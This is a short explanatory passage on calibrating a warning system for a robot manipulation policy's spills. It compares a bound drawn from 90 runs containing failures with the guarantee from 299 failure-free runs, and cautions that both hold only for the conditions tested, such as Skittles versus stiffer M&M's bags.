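Calibrating on recorded failures can take fewer runs. If a policy spills in one run out of ten, about 90 runs yield nine spills, enough to calibrate a warning system that misses at most 10% of spills. By Feldman and colleagues' formula, spills without warning then occur in at most 1% of runs. But this limit holds only on average over calibration sets and assumes that the engineer knows the policy's spill rate, so it is weaker than the guarantee from 299 runs without a spill.

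Either number applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand successful lifts of Skittles bags wouldn't have revealed the trouble with the stiffer M&M's bags. If the engineer retrains the encoder or lowers the filter's safety margin, testing has to start over.
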